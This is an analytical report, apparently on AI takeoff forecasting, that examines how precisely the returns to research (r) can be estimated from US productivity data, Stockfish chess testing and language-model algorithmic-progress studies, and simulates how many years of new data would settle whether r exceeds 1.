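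Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, doubt that wages can correct for talent at all. The correction works only if pay rises in line with ability, and they argue that researchers' pay varies much less than their output. For example, Hewlett-Packard paid Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, $25,000 in 1976, about 1.22 times the average for a male graduate. They also question Bloom and colleagues' estimate of an 18-fold rise in chip researchers. The rise becomes 8-fold if one counts only semiconductor research, a correction that Bloom and colleagues made themselves. Three further assumptions, about new uses for semiconductors, declining talent and ageing companies, turn the rise into a fall by half. Guzey and colleagues don't believe this last figure, but offer it to show that the estimate is fragile.

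The critics' main complaint about the economy-wide data, and the more damaging one, is that the output measure, total factor productivity, reflects a lot besides new ideas. American total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Bloom and colleagues replied that exponential growth still seems to require at least exponential growth in research effort, but they did not address the complaint about total factor productivity. Erdil and colleagues think their own failure to reject λ = 0 strengthens the critics' case, because a good fit would have been some evidence that Bloom and colleagues had chosen the right series.

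*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents as a direct count of ideas and finds that American firms now obtain more patents per unit of research, but that their growth after allowing for patents has declined. The data, described in an earlier version of the paper, follow the patenting of all American firms over 46 years. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas too. But if this result is right, the β of 5.42 combines the difficulty of finding ideas with whatever else has held back growth, and no extension of the same two series would separate them.

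### Eleven years of Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is a much cleaner case. Its contributors test proposed changes on Fishtest, a platform that spreads test games over many computers. The standard measure of chess strength is the Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. Erdil and colleagues convert rating gains into software efficiency by asking how much extra computing would have produced the same gain. They find that a gain of about 99 Elo points corresponds to a doubling of efficiency. This gives 255 readings of A. For research input, they use the number of tests Fishtest completed each day, averaged over the previous 30 days.

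Eleven years of chess data gave a log standard error for r of about 0.18, slightly smaller than the one from 66 years of American productivity data. The gain in precision was much larger for the separate exponents. The standard error is 14% of the estimate for β and 20% for λ, against 46% and 62% in the American data. In the chess data, the number of tests tracked efficiency much less closely than research input tracked productivity in the American data, so it is possible to see what happens when one changes without the other.

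The chess input also passes the test that the American one failed. If testing had no effect on progress, a result this strong would appear only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted one model with λ free and another with λ fixed at zero to the first 80% of the readings, then compared their predictions for the rest. The model with λ free gave the later readings about 16 times the probability that the other model did. They call this a slight advantage and add that other controls or a different model could overturn the finding.

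They chose the 80% cut-off because an earlier one would have left the 2020 jump, when the neural network arrived, out of the first part of the data. Both models would then have fitted the shocks with something close to a bell curve. An analyst with only the first seven years of data would have badly underestimated how lumpy chess progress can be. Even the full model, which allows for sudden jumps, rarely produces one as large as the 2020 jump in simulations.

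Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates puts r at 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value and on the opposite side of the threshold. This shortcut can overstate r. If testing had stayed flat for eleven years, contributors would still have found improvements, and dividing efficiency growth by zero would have made r infinite. With the fitted r of 0.825, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. On this model, the rest of the 55% was temporary and came from the leap of 2020 and the quick gains available while efficiency was still catching up with the effort going into the project.

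This should worry anyone who uses the shortcut for AI. The estimates of r for computer vision and language models rely on the assumption of steady growth, which was badly wrong in the one software field where researchers could check it. Summaries can also obscure the chess result. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25 for software and cites as the basis the work of Erdil and colleagues on fields including computer chess, for which the estimate is 0.825.

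The 0.825 figure calls for caution, partly because it may depend on how the model treats luck. The model can assume that luck affects each unit of research separately, or that it affects all the research under way at a given moment. These assumptions lead to nearly identical equations, but Erdil and colleagues report that choosing between such versions substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

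Research input may also respond to progress, which would bias the estimate of λ. If people run more tests when the program is improving quickly, a fit will attribute to the tests progress that would have happened anyway, and the estimate will be too high. If they work harder when progress stalls, it will be too low. Economists deal with this by finding an "instrument", something that affects progress only by changing research input. A power cut that took half the test computers offline would be ideal. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none they trusted more than the assumption it would replace. A longer record from the same project would have the same bias.

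### How much longer chess would take

An r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15 has a 95% range of about 0.53 to 1.12. Even if r is exactly 0.825, data this precise would have only about a 21% chance of showing that it is below 1.

For 80% power, the standard error must fall to 0.175/2.8 = 0.0625, from its current value of 2.4 times that. If the error falls with √T, as it does when shocks are permanent, the 11-year record must become 2.4² = 5.76 times as long, or 63 years, which requires 52 more years of data. If the error falls with T^1.5, as it eventually does when shocks fade, the record must become 1.8 times as long, or 20 years, which requires 9 more. The same calculations on the log scale give 66 and 10 more years. All these calculations are original to this report and assume that future data are as good as past data.

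Chess probably lies between the two rates. With a β of 0.476, shocks fade at about 26% a year while efficiency grows by 55% a year, but they fade at about 9% a year once growth slows to the 19% that testing can sustain. Eleven years is too short for the T^1.5 rule to apply in full at either fading rate. The formula for partly faded shocks from the statistical theory gives a wait of about 14 more years at the faster fading rate and 21 at the slower one.

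The chess record pins down λ − β more precisely. The reported errors imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors in λ and β, which gives λ − β, estimated at −0.08, a standard error of about 0.075. An error that small would distinguish the 17-month and 44-month cases for AI, where λ − β is 0.39 and 0.14 respectively. A decade of data with irregular input can therefore narrow down the speed considerably and still leave it uncertain whether there is any acceleration.

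### Which record AI resembles

If permanent shocks account for all of the reported error in r, each of the two records implies a ratio of noise to growth, s/gA. This assumption is crude, since the fits did more than divide growth rates, but it puts the records on a common scale. The table shows how many years of AI data would be needed to distinguish r from 1 at each ratio (original calculations, using the short formula for permanent shocks).

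| Source of the noise figure | s/gA | Years if r = 1.2 | Years if r = 1.5 | Years if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1.8 | 775 | 157 | 63 |
| Stockfish | 0.60 | 86 | 17 | 7 |
| Stockfish, adjusted for AI's faster growth | 0.43 | 43 | 9 | 3 |

The last row scales the chess noise to AI software, whose efficiency grows about twice as fast as Stockfish's did. In the noise model that Erdil and colleagues fitted, with bell-curve shocks, doubling the pace of progress doubles the variance of the shocks, so their typical size rises by a factor of only 1.4. This gives an s of about 0.47 for AI, close to the 0.5 used in the earlier examples. The calculation assumes that AI progress is lumpy in the same way as chess progress, which nobody has established.

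AI data is likely to resemble chess data more than US productivity data in how noisy it is. Recessions, oil prices and idle factories all affect total factor productivity, but they don't make algorithms worse.

On correlation, AI looks more like the American economy than like chess. Spending on AI research and the efficiency of AI software have both risen quickly and fairly steadily, the same pattern that reduced 67 readings to the equivalent of three. Chan and colleagues add that computing for AI grew rapidly over the same period and that some software advances help only at large scale, a complication that neither of the older records has to the same degree. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains with a lot of training computing and fairly small ones with little. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from the growth in computing.

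If AI data combine the noise of the chess data with the correlation of the American productivity data, the estimate of r could narrow at roughly the rate in the lower rows of the table, while λ and β stay poorly known for much longer. Separating λ from β requires irregular input, which Stockfish's testing record had but the American economy almost entirely lacked over 66 years.

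## Measured AI progress and the errors that more years do not remove

Anyone can measure Stockfish's progress by playing an old version against a new one on the same computer. Language models are harder to compare this way because a newer model has usually been trained with far more computing power as well as better algorithms. Analysts have to estimate how much of the improvement came from each, and then decide whose work counts as research input. A mistake in either step can distort r by the same proportion every year, and collecting more years of data would not correct it.

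### Efficiency estimated from text prediction

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on three standard bodies of text. The results measure "loss", which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They start from a scaling law, an equation in which loss falls as developers add training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They represent research by assuming that each parameter and each unit of data became more effective at a constant rate. The best fit implies that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In logarithmic terms, gA is 0.99 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 1.85.

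That interval alone gives r a log standard error of about 0.30, even if gI is known exactly (original arithmetic).

That figure assumes the equation is right. The team tried around 90 versions of it, and several predicted held-out models almost equally well. When they pooled the ten best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which raises the log standard error to 0.63. The NeurIPS version of the paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which equation to use, and data on more models would help only if they ruled out some of the equations.

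Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. No comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with close to modern amounts of computing. According to the study, better algorithms and larger training runs also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

How developers choose the size of a training run can also bias the estimate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the data don't capture all of an algorithm's quality, and that developers may consider the unmeasured part when deciding how much computing to use. If those with the best algorithms train the largest models, a statistical fit attributes some of the algorithms' gains to computing. Because computing rose every year, the fit then attributes too much of the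 overall trend to it and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with good algorithms use less computing instead, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Whitfill's note as a reason to think the total gain could be about ten times smaller. This would affect r less than a tenfold cut suggests, because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the total gain. Cutting the total from 22,000 to 2,200 lowers the growth rate by only 23%.

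Other estimates of progress are similar, but they measure different quantities, so their agreement does not show that any of those quantities is the right one for r. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8 months refers to training compute, the 6 months is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the 7½ months comes from the falling price of open models after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.

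### Efficiency estimated from benchmarks

Predicting text is only loosely related to the abilities that matter for research. Benchmarks test those abilities more directly, but on most of them the best models score near the maximum within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and as capability rises the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can cover a longer period than any single benchmark.

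Separating the effect of research from that of computing requires an estimate of k, the capability that extra computing adds when the algorithms stay the same. The estimate comes from three families of LLaMA models. Each family contains four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so the differences within a family should come from computing. The average k is 0.168. Better algorithms added about 0.297 units of capability a year at the frontier, and dividing this by k gives the equivalent increase in the natural log of computing. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

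The same calculation can start from the overall trend. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and the average figures imply that training computing grew by about 1.5 a year in logarithmic terms, or 4.5-fold. Then (original arithmetic):

gA = (growth in capability / k) − growth in computing

With a k of 0.168 this gives 1.77, again about 6-fold. But k varies a lot between model families. It is 0.20 for the LLaMA 2 models, which implies a 4-fold saving a year, and 0.12 for the LLaMA 3.1 models, which implies a 20-fold saving. Allowing for the error within each family, the range is from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. The logarithm of 20 is 2.2 times the logarithm of 4, so using LLaMA 3.1 instead of LLaMA 2 more than doubles r.

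Another five years of data on frontier models would make the estimate of capability growth more precise, though its 95% interval is already fairly narrow, at 0.45 to 0.67. The new data would not improve the estimate of k, which comes from twelve models that already exist.

The formula also shows why more years of data cannot separate the effect of research from that of computing when the two grow in step. Suppose an analyst had no data on model families and knew only that capability rose by 0.55 a year while computing rose by 1.5. The data would fit either a k of 0.12 with very fast research or a k of 0.37 with no research progress. If computing keeps growing at the same rate, both explanations predict the same straight line, however long the record runs.

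The choice of output series also affects predictions of speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that reaching a tenfold pace would take 17 months, starting with a doubling in 4.5 months, which they take from the 6-fold estimate. The growth rate of 1.1 a year in Ho and Whitfill's language-model example implies a first doubling in about 7.6 months. Using that figure instead, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the 17 months to 29 (original arithmetic).

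### Gains that grow with computing

Both studies treat software efficiency as a single number that applies to small and large training runs alike. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. Together, all the changes they tested cut the computing needed 7.9-fold at this scale. That is less than the 21.7-fold they would have got by multiplying the separate savings, because some improvements partly duplicate each other. The total stayed under 100-fold even when they included published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test.

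Most of the missing gain appears when the models get larger. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at one loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 levels of computing. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data, multiplies that by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives 91%, a figure from the paper's first version that applied to the larger training runs of 2025.

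These are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve becomes a large error at the scale of 2023 models. The experiments also leave out changes to training data and the advances in reinforcement learning since 2023.

If the finding is broadly right, though, efficiency can appear to grow even after research has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, with more computing every year. The developer's efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so it shows no growth by that measure. An analyst using the LSTM as the reference would record a gA of 0.49 even though researchers had discovered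 nothing new.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using the paper's first version. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in computing, but would have risen 155-fold if every training run had been held at 10^18 operations. That limit lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which roughly halves gA and therefore r. This is why Chan and colleagues expect historical estimates to overstate r for a period in which computing grows slowly or not at all.

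However, the halving depends on freezing computing at a very small scale. The 21,400-fold gain is the difference between old and new algorithms at the scale of 2025, so a developer who had owned 2025's computers all along would have received all of it. If research were automated tomorrow and the stock of computing then stopped growing, the stock would already be very large, and any new algorithm that works best at scale would help immediately. But the developer would lose the extra benefit that old discoveries yield as training runs grow. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the measured gA comes from that benefit at today's frontier.

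Other analysts ask how quickly later developers can match a level of performance already reached by others. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that this rate might be 60-fold a year, ten times the central benchmark estimate. In the discussion of the result, dropping two data points lowers one version of the estimate from 1.76 to 1.64, apparently mostly because of one model, Grok 3. If those figures are exponents of ten, as the 60-fold estimate suggests, the rate falls from about 58-fold to 44-fold. The data also exclude proprietary models that lack good estimates of training compute.

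Catching up also differs from advancing the frontier. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a shortcut called distillation that the first developer to reach that level of performance did not have. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their benchmark estimate because the computing in the final training run can understate the total used to make them.

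Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It adds that better training data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most software progress. If so, research input should include the money that developers spend on writing, buying and filtering data, which the usual series leave out.

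### Papers, staff and computers

For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. The count misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the transformer's "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on computer vision. It also captures little of the work of people who train models at companies and publish nothing. Ho and Whitfill's other measure, OpenAI's staff and computing, misses the academic research that OpenAI builds on and any research that AI systems now do themselves.

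Chan and colleagues note that leaving out a field does not bias the estimate of r if the field grows at the same rate as the ones included. Equal growth is unlikely when the subject is young. Erdil and colleagues observe that narrow measures of input often grow much faster than broad ones at first, because they start from a lower base. Ho and Whitfill suspect this applies to OpenAI. Adding universities would probably slow the growth of measured input and raise the estimate of r.

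The OpenAI series gives an r of 0.96, because research input grew by about 1.15 a year and software efficiency by 1.1. The 1.15 depends on giving computing a weight of 0.67, which comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, on the theory that in a competitive market each input's share of spending reflects its contribution. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries, which makes computing's share 59%. Counting only research staff, adding their equity and using a broader definition of research raises the share to about 75%, and 0.67 is the average of the two shares. Across that range, r stays between 0.93 and 0.99. Leaving computing out changes r much more, to 1.29, because staff alone grew by 0.85 a year.

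The r of about 1.9 from paper counts corresponds to an input growing by 0.58 a year, half as fast as OpenAI's input. The table combines both inputs with several measures of software efficiency, using this report's own calculations.

| Measure of software efficiency | gA | r with OpenAI's staff and computing | r with paper counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains rebuilt from experiments, 2.1-fold a year | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
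| Text prediction, halving every 8.4 months | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill's figure, 3-fold a year | 1.1 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| Joined benchmarks, 6-fold a year | 1.79 | 1.56 | 3.1 |
| Catch-up, 60-fold a year | 4.09 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

Changing either series raises the 0.96 in the third row above the threshold of 1, to 1.9 with paper counts or to 1.56 with the joined benchmarks. With OpenAI's inputs, r would equal 1 if k were about 0.21, and the LLaMA 2 models have a k of 0.20.

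None of these entries is a serious estimate. The OpenAI figures cover 2022 to 2025, while some of the efficiency figures go back to 2012. Every entry also assumes steady growth, an assumption that was badly wrong for chess. The paper counts look more favourable to acceleration in every row only because they grow more slowly, which is not evidence that they measure research better.

### Why the error stays the same size

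Even a very incomplete series can give the right r if the share it misses stays constant. A count that always misses half of the researchers, for example, grows at the same rate as the true number. But if the missing share changes steadily, the estimate of r is wrong, and more years of data don't correct it. Suppose that true research input grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year and recorded input at 0.58. After three years, true input has risen about 32-fold and recorded input about 6-fold. After ten years, the figures are about 99,000-fold and 330-fold. The estimate of r is about twice the true value at both dates, because recorded input grows at about half the true rate throughout.

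Random shocks behave differently because good and bad years partly cancel. If the shocks are permanent, the two kinds of error combine as follows:

(log standard error of r)² = (s/gA)² / T + (persistent error)²

Here s is again the typical size of a year's shock, and T is the number of years. Only the first term shrinks as T grows.

The gap between the two input measures gives a rough size for the persistent error. Their estimates of r, 1.9 and 0.96, differ by 0.68 on the log scale. If each series has an independent error of typical size τ, the typical difference between them is √2 × τ, so τ is about 0.48. Averaging the two on the log scale gives an r of 1.35 with a persistent error of 0.48/√2, or 0.34, which rounds down to 0.3.

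The error estimate of 0.34 rests on only two input series and could easily be too low. Both series might be wrong in the same direction, and the gap between them would not show that shared error. The output series add more error. Their growth rates of 1.1 and 1.79 differ by 0.49 on the log scale, and treating this gap in the same way raises the total error from 0.34 to 0.42. But if the truth must lie between the two input measures and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the input error is only 0.2.

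The persistent error of 0.3 exceeds 0.23, the largest standard error that would let an analyst distinguish an r of 1.9 from 1 with 80% power. With an s of 0.5, the combined log standard error is 0.40 after three years, 0.33 after ten and 0.31 after thirty, and it never falls below 0.3. Even with unlimited data, only an r above about 2.3 or below about 0.43 would be distinguishable from 1 with that power. If the persistent error is a single draw from a bell curve, unlimited data would give a 57% chance of detecting an r of 1.9, a 20% chance for 1.39 and a 9% chance for 1.2 (original calculations).

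If the error were 0.2 instead of 0.3, an analyst could detect an r of 1.9 with about 16 years of data, compared with 4 years if random shocks were the only source of error. Reducing the error by this amount would help more than adding any number of years to the present series.

### How later data could reduce it

A persistent error lasts only while analysts keep using the same series and the missing share keeps changing at the same rate, and neither has to continue. In an invented example, one company does a tenth of all relevant research and its input grows by 1.15 a year, while everyone else's grows by 0.3. Total input grows by 0.56 a year over the first three years, so an analyst who counted only the company would get an r about half the right value. But the company soon does most of the research. Over ten years, total input grows by 0.92 a year, and the gap between the narrow and broad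 growth rates falls from 0.72 to 0.22 on the log scale. If the difference between OpenAI and the paper counts is of this kind, it will shrink as more years of data are added.

Paper counts could also grow slowly because companies have stopped publishing, in which case the counts would become less informative every year.

Later data can also expose a bad measure of research input if the candidate measures stop moving together. If OpenAI's hiring stalled while the number of papers kept rising, software efficiency would presumably follow the input that matters more. Analysts could check whether each input improves predictions of progress, a test that the chess data passed and the American productivity data failed. New families of models trained with a common recipe would help measure output, since each gives a new estimate of k and could show whether the LLaMA 3.1 figure is a fluke.

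Changes in the pace of progress are harder to use. Ho and colleagues found a break in the benchmark trend around April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast, which is a reason to doubt that growth has been steady. In simulations, their method could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also found a break in an average of 38% of the simulated records that had none. Even if the break in capability were real, an analyst could not tell from it alone whether algorithms or computing had caused it.

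A slowdown in computing would be more useful, because it would break the correlation that makes the two hard to separate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the fact that the computing used for training and the "time horizon", the length of task in human working time that AI systems can complete, both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, spending on computing also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so the time horizon must grow in proportion to computing. The model assumes that a software-only acceleration cannot happen.

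Suppose the growth of training computing halved, from 1.5 to 0.75 a year, and research carried on as before. Capability would then grow by 0.46 units a year instead of 0.55 if k is 0.12, and by 0.40 if k is 0.20. The present trend has a standard error of about 0.056, so telling 0.46 from 0.40 with 80% power would require a trend estimate about 2.6 times as precise as today's. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, capability growth would also halve, to about 0.28, because capability on the benchmark scale rises in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. That is at least 0.12 below either of the other predictions, so a trend estimate about 1.3 times as precise as today's would be enough to detect the difference (original calculations).

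This comparison assumes that the slowdown in computing affects algorithmic progress immediately. But researchers would still have ideas from earlier experiments to apply, so for a year or two progress could look independent of computing even if it wasn't. A shortage of computers would probably also reduce the number of experiments, and an analyst with only public data could not separate the effect of fewer experiments from that of smaller training runs.

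## Simulating future data and future estimates

The waiting times so far each assume a particular value of r, such as 1.2 or 1.9. Nobody knows the true value, so anyone deciding whether to wait for more data needs to know how likely the data are to show whether r is above or below 1 by a given year, averaged over the values r might have. To estimate this, an analyst can simulate many possible worlds, each with its own r, generate the records researchers in each world would collect by that year, and count how often those records are enough to tell.

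Nobody appears to have published such a simulation for r. Forethought ran simulations that start from a range of values for r and trace how fast AI would improve after full automation, but did not examine how quickly new data would narrow that range. Erdil and colleagues developed most of the methods needed to simulate that. They worked out how to add random shocks to the Jones law and how to fit the noisy version to short records.

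### The steps

1. Draw a value of λ and a value of β from a prior. Their ratio is the true r for this run.
2. Choose a path for research input, for example growth of 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, and use it in every run.
3. Generate software efficiency year by year. Under the Jones law, A^β rises each year by βθ times the year's average of I^λ. If β and θ are both 0.5 and A and I both start at 1, a year of constant input raises A^0.5 from 1 to 1.25, so A rises to 1.56. Then add a random shock.
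4. Turn the true values into recorded ones. Each reading of A gets its own measurement error. Each run also gets one persistent error, which multiplies the recorded growth rate of research input by the same factor every year. With a typical size of 0.3 on the log scale, as the gap between the two input series for language models suggests, the recorded growth rate is typically about 35% too high or 26% too low.
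5. After each further year, refit the model to all the data recorded so far. For every combination of λ and β, multiply its prior probability by the probability of seeing that record if the combination were true. After rescaling, the results give an updated probability that r is above 1.
6. Call the answer settled if that probability is above 95% or below 5%. Repeat all the steps with new draws, then count the share of runs that are settled after 2 years, 5 years and so on, and the share of settled answers that are wrong.

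A thousand runs would estimate each share with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Over 25 years they would require 25,000 refits, which is a lot of computing but feasible. The refits need a prior because the early records are short. Erdil and colleagues point out that conventional methods need at least four data points to estimate the Jones law with even a simple noise term. They also found that some of the more efficient Bayesian fitting methods can struggle when data are scarce.

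### Choices that change the result

The simulation would make future data look much more informative if its first step used Erdil and colleagues' wide priors for λ and β. Under those priors, r is above 2 or below 0.5 about 73% of the time, and values that far from 1 are easy to detect. A bell curve matched to Forethought's range for r puts only 29% of its probability on those values (original calculations).

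In the third step, the analyst chooses what kind of shock to add. Shocks added to A^β fade as progress returns to its long-run path. To make shocks permanent, the analyst can let θ, the constant that sets the pace of research, follow a random walk. Because analysts working with real data won't know which kind of shock the data contain, a useful simulation would also generate permanent shocks, refit the data as if the shocks faded, and count the false answers.

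Sudden jumps in software efficiency distort estimates most when the record is short. Suppose one jump adds 1 to ln A, which makes software 2.7 times as efficient. In a five-year record, this raises the measured growth rate from 1.1 to 1.3 a year and the estimate of ln r by 0.17, nearly the difference between an r of 1 and an r of 1.2. In a 25-year record, the same jump raises the estimate by less than 0.04. If yearly shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, an upward jump at least this large happens about once in 44 years. The sudden gain in computer chess in 2020 is a reason to also run simulations with more frequent jumps.

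The path of research input mainly affects how well λ and β can be estimated separately. Suppose that r is 1.2 and that input growth halves, from 0.92 to 0.46 a year. Growth in software efficiency eventually halves too, from 1.1 to 0.55 a year, at a speed that depends on β. After two years, it has fallen to 0.66 if β is 1, but only to 0.90 if β is 0.224. After five years, ln A differs by about 1.0 between the two cases. Permanent shocks with an s of 0.5 would typically move ln A by 1.1 over the same period, so a single slowdown would give only weak evidence about β (original calculations). A simulation with smooth input growth would leave out even that evidence.

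### A shortcut when growth is steady

If growth is steady and shocks are permanent, a short calculation can stand in for the full simulation. The figures here, all original calculations, assume that:

- before any new data arrive, ln r follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.63, which matches the centre and spread of Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6;
- software efficiency grows by 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms, with permanent shocks of 0.5;
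- readings of software efficiency are exact, and the growth of research input is known apart from any persistent error;
- the new data are independent of the evidence behind the prior.

The prior puts the chance that r is above 1 at 61%, so the question starts out wide open.

| Years of new data | Chance of a settled answer, no persistent error | Chance of a settled answer, persistent error of 0.3 |
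|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 28% |
| 5 | 61% | 37% |
| 10 | 72% | 41% |
| 25 | 82% | 44% |

With a persistent error of 0.3, the chance never passes 46%, however long the record.

The 37% for five years of data with a persistent error comes from the following steps. The variance of the new estimate of ln r is the contribution from the shocks plus the contribution from the persistent error:

(0.5/1.1)²/5 + 0.3² = 0.041 + 0.090 = 0.131

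The variance of the prior is 0.63², or 0.397. To combine two independent sources of evidence, add the reciprocals of their variances and take the reciprocal of the sum:

1 / (1/0.397 + 1/0.131) = 0.099

The analyst's updated belief about ln r has a standard deviation of 0.314, the square root of 0.099. The probability that r is above 1 exceeds 95% when the updated mean is above 0.517, which is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and drops below 5% when the mean is below −0.517.

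The assumptions determine how far the updated mean is likely to move. On average it stays at 0.18. Its variance is the amount by which the data reduce the analyst's variance, 0.397 − 0.099 = 0.298, which gives a standard deviation of 0.546. The upper limit of 0.517 is 0.62 standard deviations above 0.18, and the updated mean has a 26.9% chance of exceeding it. The lower limit is 1.28 standard deviations below 0.18, and the chance of falling below it is 10.1%. The total chance of the updated mean landing outside the limits is therefore 37%.

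The same formulas show that 25 years of data with a persistent error of 0.3 give about as much information as 2.1 years without it, and an endless record would give only as much as 2.3 years. This is why the 44% chance after 25 years in the right-hand column is so close to the chance after two years in the middle column.

Changing the shocks has a large effect only if there is no persistent error. Doubling their size to 1 cuts the chance of a settled answer after ten years from 72% to 47%. If shocks instead fade as they would with a β of 1, and the analyst knows this, the chances after 2, 5, 10 and 25 years rise to about 61%, 84%, 93% and 98%. But with a persistent error of 0.3, fading shocks raise the five-year chance only from 37% to 44%.

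Analysts may not know that their estimates have a persistent error. If they left out a real error of 0.3, they would announce a settled answer after ten years in about 74% of runs, although the data justify one in only 41%. About 7% of the announced answers would be wrong. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest when r is near the threshold of 1. If r were exactly 1, these analysts would still announce that it was above or below 1 in about 47% of runs.

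The assumption that new data are independent of the prior is optimistic. Forethought's central estimate started from the computer vision figure, which relies on a count of people who publish papers. If analysts use similar counts in future, any error in the counts will affect both the prior and the new data, and the combined estimate will look more certain than it is.

The shortcut also assumes that software efficiency grows at the same rate whatever r is. In a full simulation with a single input path, a low r would mean slow growth. If input grew at 0.92 a year and r were 0.5, software efficiency would grow by only 0.46 a year, so shocks of the same size would be much larger relative to growth. Unless the shocks also shrank, it would take longer to show that r is below 1 than the table implies.

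### Early answers come mostly from extreme values

With five years of new data and no persistent error, the estimate of r from the new data alone would have to be above about 1.39 or below about 0.69 to settle the question. With two years, it would have to be above about 1.73 or below about 0.53. The chance that the estimate falls outside these limits depends heavily on the true r.

| True r | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 25 years, persistent error of 0.3 |
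|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| 1.2 | 13% | 23% | 36% | 65% | 14% |
| 1.39 | 25% | 49% | 75% | 98% | 26% |
| 1.9 | 62% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |

These figures include the few runs in which the answer is wrong. In the first row every settled answer is wrong, because r is neither above nor below 1. The chances are somewhat higher than the earlier waiting times suggest, partly because a 95% probability is a looser standard than the two-sided test used for those times, and partly because the prior puts more weight on values above 1.

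If r is above 2 or below 0.5, the chance of a settled answer within two years is about 86%. For values in between, it averages about 25%. The overall chance therefore rises quickly at first, as the extreme cases are resolved, then more slowly. It rises by 18 percentage points between the second and fifth years, but by only 10 points between the tenth and twenty-fifth. The cases still unresolved by then are mostly ones where r is close to 1.

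Data can rule out the most dramatic outcomes even when they don't settle the main question. In a typical run with a true r of 1.2, five years of data without persistent error reduce the chance that r is above 1.9 from 23% to 1%. With a persistent error of 0.3, the data exclude only values above about 2.5. Someone worried mainly about a very fast acceleration could therefore learn something useful years before anyone knew whether there would be an acceleration.

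### How fast climate researchers expected to learn

Climate economists have run simulations like this since the 1990s to estimate how long it would take to learn the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They also found that researchers can rule out extreme values first. Like r, the climate sensitivity is a ratio. It equals the heating effect of the extra carbon dioxide divided by the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming.

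*Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution* (Kelly and Kolstad, 1999) models a planner who updates beliefs about the climate each year while random weather obscures the warming trend. The planner does not know the heat capacity of the ocean, which affects how quickly the planet warms. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) reports that learning this heat capacity took about 90 years.

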